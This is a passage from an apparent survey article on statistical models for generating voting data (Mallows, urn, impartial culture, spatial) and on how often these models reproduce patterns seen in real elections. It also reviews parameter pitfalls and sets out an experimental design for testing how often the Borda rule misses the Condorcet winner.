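| Spotify charts, one country over a month | 98% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Formula 1 races | 84% | 90% | 77% | 97% |
| Tour de France | 75% | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| City rankings | 37% | 46% | 84% | 60% |
| All 12 datasets | 86% | 88% | 88% | 94% |

On average, Borda was no better than plurality at finding the Condorcet winner, but it was much better for cities and much worse for Formula 1. Perhaps it did worse for Formula 1 because a driver who is fastest on most laps drops to the bottom on a lap with a pit stop, and so loses many Borda points but only one first place. A Mallows vote with moderate dispersion almost never puts the best candidate last.

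Some of the elections had no Condorcet winner because of ties rather than cycles, since two candidates can tie when there are 30 voters. In 8% of the elections, some candidate was unbeaten but had at least one tie. Every candidate lost to another in only about 6% of the elections, compared with about 35% for the city rankings.

The city data rank 216 cities by 12 indicators, such as health care and pollution. Large cities often do well on health care and badly on pollution, so some of the rankings are nearly opposites. According to Boehmer and Schaar, this was the first known real dataset clearly closer to antagonism than to stratification. A Mallows model with one central ranking can't produce this pattern, but a mixture of two opposed groups can. All 500 city elections come from the same 12 rankings, so they amount to a single example. Each election draws 30 votes from those rankings and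 has only about 11 different ballots, so it contains identical votes that were not in the original data.

Boehmer and Schaar also found that the rankings tended to agree more about the order of candidates near the top than near the bottom. In the Mallows model, the expected agreement is the same at both ends. The model does fit another of their findings, that rankings agree more about which candidates are good or bad than about which are average.

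Only 1.3% of the elections were single-peaked, and nearly all of these came from boxing rankings that hardly changed from week to week. The study also counted how many candidates had to be removed to make each election single-peaked, which is a fairer test than checking whether every voter fits. Removing up to six of the 15 candidates was enough in about 28% of the elections.

The study did not compare its elections with the Mallows or urn models and left that for future work.

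### Majority cycles in 253 national polls

Political preferences are closer to what most voting theory is about. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries. About 424,000 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The study turned these ratings into rankings, keeping ties and placing unrated parties or candidates last.

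A cycle left only one of the 253 elections, the 2011 Peruvian presidential election, without a Condorcet winner. Weighting the respondents to correct for under-represented groups removed the cycle. Across all the elections, five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle, or 0.06%. That is close to the rate in the three-film Netflix elections. At their rates for large electorates, IAC would have produced about 500 cycles and IC about 700.

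To see whether the result was due to chance, Barbaro and Kurella resampled the respondents in each survey 10,000 times. In 232 of the 253 elections, no resample had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Filling in the missing ratings and adding random noise to break ties had little effect on the overall result.

A single Mallows model correctly predicts that cycles will be very rare, but it wrongly predicts that the Condorcet winner in a large electorate will also have the most first places. In parliamentary elections with proportional representation, the Condorcet winner in the surveys was the largest party only 61% of the time. The Dutch party D66, for instance, was the Condorcet winner in 2017 but finished fourth with 12% of the vote. Some of this gap may come from tactical voting or from differences between the survey respondents and the people who voted.

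A spatial model explains such winners more easily, because a party in the middle can be acceptable to most voters and the favourite of few. Fewer than 20% of the Dutch respondents ranked D66 last in a comparison with the conservative VVD and the green party GroenLinks. Across the surveys, distance on a left-right scale accounted for about half of the variation in ratings, but in 83% of the elections it took two or three dimensions to describe the ratings.

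The same data are kinder to Borda than to plurality. The Borda winner was the Condorcet winner in 93.4% of cases.

### Ballots that stop early

The Mallows and urn models, in their basic forms, always produce complete rankings, but real voters often rank only a few candidates even when they can rank them all. In *An autocomplete model for elections*, Duchin and Tapp (2026) studied 1,070 Scottish local elections with 3 to 14 candidates and found that only about 11.6% of the ballots ranked everyone. The original map requires complete rankings, so placing these elections on it means inventing the missing part of almost nine in ten ballots.

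A newer way of comparing elections accepts short ballots and different numbers of candidates. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2025), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, describe each election by three numbers:

- Agreement is the average majority margin over all pairs of candidates, as a share of the voters. If the share of voters who rank neither candidate is larger than the margin, that share counts instead.
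- Polarisation measures how much better two ballots represent the electorate than one ballot does.
- Diversity measures how far voters remain from the nearest of a few representative ballots, averaged over one to five representatives.

In the nine-voter election, the margins are one, one and three votes, so agreement is 5/27, or 0.19. The most representative single ballot is B > C > A, and the distances from it to the nine ballots add up to 11 swaps. With two representatives, A > B > C and C > B > A, the total falls to two swaps, with each ballot measured to the nearer of the two. Polarisation is therefore high, at 0.67, while diversity is 0.19. In one of the Irish constituencies, polarisation was only 0.16, and agreement and diversity were both about 0.4.

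The distance between two elections is the straight-line distance between their sets of three numbers. Faliszewski and colleagues also extended the positionwise distance to short ballots by spreading the unranked candidates evenly over the remaining places. If a voter ranks only A, the extended positionwise distance treats the voter's preference between B and C as unknown, while the three-number distance treats B and C as equally bad in the voter's view.

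The study recommends the three-number distance, which better showed when elections of different sizes came from the same model. Cutting ballots to their top half also changed this distance by less than 5% of the maximum for most models, though by up to 15% for IC and 30% for antagonism.

### The urn model on the newer map

Faliszewski and colleagues used the three numbers to map much of PrefLib without completing any ballots or removing any candidates. Most of the real elections fell among spatial elections with two to ten dimensions, Mallows elections with a norm-φ between 0.2 and 0.7, and urn elections with an α between 0.2 and 0.5. They conclude that the urn model can produce realistic elections, contrary to what several of them had argued before.

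The study also lists the closest model for a selection of elections. An urn model, usually with an α of about 0.3 or 0.4, was closest to all ten from New South Wales. This may be because there were only four to eight candidates and many voters ranked just a few of them, so large groups cast the same ballot. A Mallows model was closest to eight of the ten Formula 1 seasons. Spatial models were closest to all ten sets of country rankings and to eight of the ten presidential elections of the American Psychological Association.

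Many of the PrefLib elections lie in an area of the map where no culture in the study, including Mallows and urn, produced elections. As on the earlier map, hardly any real elections were near antagonism.

Some of the matches are misleading because the agreement score counts leaving out the same candidates as agreeing about them. One Minneapolis election has 379 candidates, and its closest model is a Mallows model with a norm-φ of 0.01, which is almost unanimity, because nearly all the voters left nearly all the candidates off their ballots. The same thing happens when the votes are charts that each list 200 songs out of more than 2,000. Two elections can also match on all three numbers and still have different winners under the same rule, so a close match does not guarantee that a model is suitable for testing voting rules.

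### Building ballots from what follows what

Duchin and Tapp generate new ballots from a real election instead of looking for a model with a few parameters. They count how often each candidate comes first, how often each candidate comes immediately after each other one, and how often a ballot ends with each candidate. They then use these frequencies to build each new ballot one name at a time, with each choice after the first depending on the previous name.

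Suppose four of ten voters vote A > B, three vote only for B, and three vote B > C. A new ballot starts with A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. After A, the next candidate is always B. After B, the ballot ends 70% of the time and continues with C 30% of the time. After C, the ballot always ends.

| Ballot | Original share | Generated share |
|---|---|---|
| A > B | 40% | 28% |
| B | 30% | 42% |
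| B > C | 30% | 18% |
| A > B > C | 0% | 12% |

The method can produce plausible ballots that nobody cast, such as A > B > C. But it bases each step only on the last candidate listed so far, so it doesn't reflect the fact that everyone who started with A stopped after B. In larger elections, it also has to avoid ranking a candidate twice, which one version does by choosing only among the candidates not yet on the ballot.

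Duchin and Tapp compared this method with two others that also build ballots from counts. One uses how often each candidate appears in each place, which is the information in a frequency matrix. The other uses the results of all head-to-head contests. They also included IC and resampling, which draws repeatedly from the real ballots. They included no Mallows or urn model because they wanted to find out which kind of count preserves the most information.

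For each of 282 Scottish elections with seven candidates, they gave the methods 20% of the ballots and tested them on the rest. Pentland Hills, a ward in Edinburgh, had 11,315 voters, so the test used about 9,050 ballots. These are the average numbers of different ballots among them:

| Source | Different ballots |
|---|---|
| Real ballots | 1,098 |
| Which candidate follows which | 1,180 |
| Places | 1,165 |
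| Head-to-head results | 3,538 |
| Resampling | 470 |
| IC | 4,204 |

The method based on places came equally close to the right number, but it often produced the wrong ballots. No voter in Pentland Hills ranked a certain Conservative first, a certain Scottish National Party candidate second and nobody else. The method based on places produced this ballot about 236 times on average, compared with 12 times for the method based on which candidate follows which. Voters often put the Conservative first and often put the Scottish National Party candidate second, but usually on different ballots, where each was next to a candidate from the same party.

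The method based on which candidate follows which on a ballot also did best at predicting complete ballots from short ones. It was the only method that did better than adding the missing candidates in random order when given only ballots with up to four names. In elections for four seats, it usually preserved most of the STV winners. A perfect score was not realistic, because even resampling the real ballots changed the winners about 6% of the time.

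With seven candidates and 9,050 voters, a Mallows model with a norm-φ of 0.75, the value that suited political elections on the first map, would produce about 3,500 different ballots, while an urn model with α = 0.2 would produce fewer than 40. The real number is between the two, although the comparison is not quite fair because Scottish voters could also cast short ballots. Neither model would place members of the same party next to each other unless they were neighbours in the central ranking or on a copied ballot.

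The Mallows and urn models can generate an election from scratch, with one number controlling how much the voters agree. Duchin and Tapp's method needs a real election, from which it takes 56 numbers when there are seven candidates.

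## How experimenters choose models and parameters

Most experimenters have no real election to imitate, so they pick a culture and set its parameters themselves. The 2025 version of the survey by Boehmer and colleagues covers 179 papers published between 2009 and 2024 at three artificial intelligence conferences (AAAI, IJCAI and AAMAS).

The survey's papers came from a keyword search of the proceedings for work on both voting and experiments, with the results checked by hand. Of the 846 papers at IJCAI in 2023, 41 passed the search and seven entered the survey. The survey excludes papers that consider only two candidates. It also does not cover journals in economics or political science, so it describes the habits of one research community.

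### What the papers used

Ranked ballots appear in 140 of the papers. Many of these papers used more than one source:

| Source of rankings | Share of the 140 papers |
|---|---|
| IC | 55% |
| Mallows, including mixtures | 30% |
| Spatial models | 23.6% |
| Urn | 15.7% |
| Single-peaked models | 10% |

Generated votes were the only data in 59.3% of the papers, while 14.3% used only real data, most often the sushi survey. About a quarter combined the two. Of all the papers, 15.7% used only IC.

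Szufa and colleagues note that about half of the papers with ranked ballots in the survey's earlier version used a single data source. The number of sources per paper has been rising, but in 2023 about half of the papers still used only one or two. The 2024 version of the survey had 130 papers with ranked ballots, so the update added ten. The published percentages imply that six of those ten combined generated and real votes, and that only one relied on IC alone. This is better than in earlier years, but ten papers is a small sample, and some older papers may also have been reclassified.

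### Usual sizes and settings

Boehmer and colleagues sort the elections in these papers into six rough types:

| Type | Candidates | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 2–30 | 2–30 |
| Institutions | 2–30 | 30–2,000 |
| Political elections | 2–20 | 2,000 or more |
| Participatory budgeting | 4–200 | 200–100,000 |
| Search for a correct order | at least as many as voters | up to 50 |
| Committee experiments | 100–500 | 100–500 |

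In the fifth type, a few judges or search engines rank many items, and the aim is to recover the true ranking. The Mallows model would suit this task, but experimenters use IC here even more often than elsewhere. IC votes have no underlying true ranking, so these experiments can measure an algorithm's speed but not its accuracy.

For the Mallows model, many authors use evenly spaced values of φ (0.1, 0.2 and so on). Others use a single value, often 0.5 or 0.8, or draw φ at random from a range. A few write the probability of a vote as proportional to e^(−φd) instead of φ^d. In that version, φ = 0 gives IC, larger values mean more agreement, and φ = 0.5 corresponds to about 0.61 on the usual scale.

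Experimenters commonly set the urn parameter α to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, or fix the raw number of copies at ten. Some papers draw α from a gamma distribution with shape 0.8 and scale 1, under which half of all elections have an α above 0.5. Szufa and colleagues chose this distribution to spread urn elections evenly between unanimity and disorder. They did not fit it to real voters, so an average over such elections does not estimate how often an outcome occurs in practice.

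### The same φ for 10 and 20 candidates

In 2014, Róbert Busa-Fekete, Eyke Hüllermeier and Balázs Szörényi tested an algorithm for eliciting rankings on Mallows data. With ten candidates, it beat a baseline algorithm when φ was small. When they repeated the test with 20 candidates and the same four values of φ, it also beat the baseline at larger values, and they concluded that its advantage was "even more pronounced".

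Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy use this case as a warning. A fixed φ means more agreement when there are more candidates, as the formula for norm-φ shows:

| φ | norm-φ, 10 candidates | norm-φ, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

An algorithm that beats its rival whenever norm-φ is below 0.4, regardless of the number of candidates, would win at the first three settings with ten candidates and at all four with 20. It would therefore seem to improve as candidates are added. The published result may still be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of adding candidates from the effect of lowering norm-φ. Matching the disagreement at φ = 0.7 with ten candidates would have required a φ of about 0.82 with 20.

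Fitted values of φ can mislead in the same way. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy imagine a survey in which people separately rank five conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones. The estimated φ is 0.5 for the conventional set and 0.9 for the provocative set, which makes opinion about the provocative set look far more divided. The corresponding norm-φ values are about 0.50 and 0.70, so much of the apparent gap comes from the difference in list length.

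### Evenly spaced values of φ

In the Mallows model with 100 candidates, a grid of φ values from 0.1 to 0.9 covers only elections in which voters largely agree. Even φ = 0.9 corresponds to a norm-φ of only 0.31, well below the 0.75 that best fitted political elections on the first map of elections.

Drawing φ uniformly between 0 and 1 has the same bias. With ten candidates, about 65% of the draws give a norm-φ below 0.5, and with 100 candidates, about 95% do. Drawing norm-φ uniformly or spacing its values evenly avoids the bias.

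### Software and mislabelled urns

The prefsampling package, which Boehmer and colleagues released with their survey, implements all these models. Another Python package, pref_voting, calls it through a single function that takes the number of candidates, the number of voters and the name of a model. The Mallows generator treats φ as the ordinary dispersion parameter unless the user turns on the normalise_phi option.

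The urn settings are easier to get wrong. The pref_voting documentation page *Generate Profiles* defines α as the normalised parameter, but then uses the same letter for the raw number of copies when it describes the preset "URN-10" as having an α of 10 and "URN-0.3" as having an α of 0.3 × m!. With five candidates, ten raw copies produce mild contagion, whereas a normalised α of 10 gives two voters the same ballot 91% of the time.

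An experimenter can tell which version a program uses by generating a few thousand two-voter profiles and counting how often the two ballots are identical. With ten or more candidates, the probability of identical ballots should be almost exactly α/(1 + α).

### One model taken as typical

Szufa and colleagues compared two quick methods for the Chamberlin–Courant rule, on elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters. One method starts with an empty committee and adds the most useful candidate at each step. The other starts with all the candidates and removes the least useful. A committee's dissatisfaction score counts how many places down each voter's ballot the best-liked member stands. The table shows the average score as a multiple of the lowest possible one:

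| Method | IC | Mallows | Urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | 1.14 | 1.04 | 2.38 |
| Removing candidates | 1.17 | 1.05 | 1.19 |

Someone who tested only on IC or Mallows votes would conclude that the methods are about equally good, with adding slightly better. But on urn votes, adding produces more than twice the lowest possible dissatisfaction. This is probably because a committee can give nearly every bloc its first choice, so the lowest possible dissatisfaction is close to zero, and missing even one bloc multiplies it.

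Single-model results remain common in new work. Durand derived the manipulation thresholds from perturbed culture alone and names Mallows, Plackett-Luce and spatial models as the next ones to try. *Query-Based Committee Selection* compares rules on elections generated from IC and from points in a square.

### What the survey recommends

Boehmer and colleagues say that no culture is best for every purpose. They distinguish three aims an experimenter may have: to cover as many kinds of election as possible, to imitate a known application, or to use realistic votes without a particular application in mind.

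For the third aim, they recommend the normalised Mallows model, the urn model with low contagion, spatial models with two or more dimensions, and real data, because these produce elections in the part of the map where most real ones fall. They would keep IC as a baseline because every experiment that uses it draws from the same distribution. For single-peaked elections, they advise using both standard generators, since results often differ between them.

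This advice depends on the map, which leaves out a good deal about an election, including who wins. The advice also concerns elections in which candidates stand as individuals. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* (2026) studies elections with parties and several districts, and objects that the Mallows model ignores the clustering of votes by party and by district. The objection seems right for party elections. The paper describes the model as "regarded as a poor approximation of real-life", but includes it among the four classes it considers.

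### Real data from one's own application

Szufa and colleagues accept that a paper on a specific practical problem may reasonably use only real data from the relevant source. For example, a professional society that wants to know whether a new rule would have changed its board elections can apply the rule to its past ballots, and no choice of φ or α can distort the result.

Experimenters who want to test voting rules on real elections usually have too few of them. Twenty past elections can show that a rule often fails, but they would probably not include a failure that occurs in one election in 100. Redrawing voters from the same ballots produces more profiles but no new candidates or issues. Researchers use real data when enough of it exists. Of the 42 surveyed papers on approval ballots, where voters mark the candidates they accept, 61.9% used real elections. Most of these elections came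 from Pabulib, a large public library of votes on how to spend city budgets.

### Extreme models that expose rare failures

Unrealistic models can also be useful, for example, in testing running time. Szufa and colleagues timed a standard solver on Dodgson's rule with 100 candidates and 100 voters. It took about four minutes on average under most cultures, half a minute on urn elections, and eight and a half minutes on caterpillar group-separable elections.

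In a caterpillar election, one candidate comes first or last on every ballot, a second comes first or last among the rest, and so on. Szufa and colleagues think such votes are unlikely to arise in practice. They had expected such orderly elections to be easy, and they doubt anyone would have thought to test them without a map that showed an empty region to fill.

This argument applies to worst cases. Developers of election software need to know that a count can take twice as long as usual, even if the ballots that cause the delay are strange. But an average meant to estimate how often a rule fails should leave out models that produce such ballots, because it would give them the same weight as realistic models.

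### Two experiments from 2026

In *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) asked how many swaps of neighbouring candidates would make an election group-separable. Group-separable elections are a broader family that includes the caterpillar kind. They used eight candidates, 96 voters and the normalised Mallows, urn, spatial, single-peaked and single-crossing models. In a single-crossing election, voters can be lined up so that each pair of candidates changes order at most once along the line. For several models they drew 1,000 elections, and to see whether the swaps changed the winner they drew 200 per model.

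The mix of models affected the answer because disordered elections, such as those from IC, were usually closest to the caterpillar kind, while elections with more structure were closer to other kinds. An appendix repeats the distance analysis on PrefLib elections.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) compares results on generated and real data. It studies rules for deciding which options a society should permit, given voters' rankings and the options each voter finds acceptable. The simplest rule permits every option that at least half the voters accept. The table shows how often this rule permitted an option that a united minority should have been able to block, by the paper's standard that a group's blocking power should be proportional to its size.

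| Data | Elections | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, six settings | 600 | 19% |
| Answers to ethical questions | 319 | 16% |
| Political surveys | 9 | 0% |
| Priorities for kidney transplants | 60 | 62% |
| Driving dilemmas | 60 | 0% |

The generated rate is close to one of the real rates and far from the other three. The 62% is weaker evidence than it seems because all 60 kidney elections use the same 301 respondents.

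One of the paper's principles applies when every voter accepts some option. That happened in 175 of the real elections about ethical questions and in all 60 about driving, but in none of the 600 generated elections, so the generated elections could not test the principle.

### A design for one question

Suppose an association elects its president by the Borda rule and wants to know how often the rule fails to elect the Condorcet winner. The number of candidates varies, so the experiment might use 3, 5, 10 and 20, with 101 and 1,001 voters. Odd numbers of voters prevent pairwise ties.

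Nine cultures would cover a reasonable range: IC, the Mallows model at three levels of norm-φ, the urn at α = 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, and spatial models in a square and a five-dimensional cube. The urn settings stay the same for every number of candidates. For the Mallows model, these are the values of φ to use:

| norm-φ | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
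| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Before the main run, the program should reproduce a known result. With three candidates and a large electorate, Borda fails to elect an existing Condorcet winner 9.9% of the time under IC and 8.9% under IAC (the urn model with α = 1/6). A clearly different figure at 1,001 voters would suggest a mistake in the code.

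For each setting, the program should keep drawing profiles until it has 10,000 with a Condorcet winner. Under IC with 20 candidates, only about 32% of large electorates have one, so reaching 10,000 takes about 31,000 draws. If the Condorcet winner ties with one other candidate for the highest Borda score, the program can record half a miss, the average result of breaking the tie with a fair coin.

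With 10,000 profiles, a rate of 9.9% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9.3% to 10.5%. With 1,000 profiles, the interval would be about 8% to 12%. Ten misses in 10,000 profiles give a rate of 0.1% and an interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18% by Wilson's method, which works better for small counts than the usual formula. If there are no misses in 10,000 profiles, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. These intervals cover only sampling error. The differences between cultures will probably be much larger, and sampling more profiles does not reduce them.

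The next step is to run the same program on real rankings, keeping each source separate. For a first comparison, published results show that Borda missed the Condorcet winner in 2.2% of the three-film Netflix elections and in 6.6% of the national polls, where the sampling interval is roughly 4% to 10%. A Mallows setting that gives almost no misses would be too optimistic for the association, wherever it falls on a map of elections. The association's own past ballots, if it kept them, should carry more weight than either source.

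The write-up should give the following for each setting:

- the numbers of candidates and voters
- φ as well as norm-φ, and the raw number of copies as well as α
- how many profiles the program drew, how many had a Condorcet winner and how many of those Borda missed
- the treatment of ties, the software version and the random seed

The association should not average the results across cultures. Of the 480 generated elections in the main collection that Szufa and colleagues used, 55% had a Condorcet winner, but that figure depends on their decision to include 80 Mallows elections, 80 urn elections and 20 from each of the other models. If Borda's miss rate stays between 2% and 7% under every plausible culture, the association has a usable answer. If it ranges from zero to 15%, the association first needs to find out how much its voters agree.
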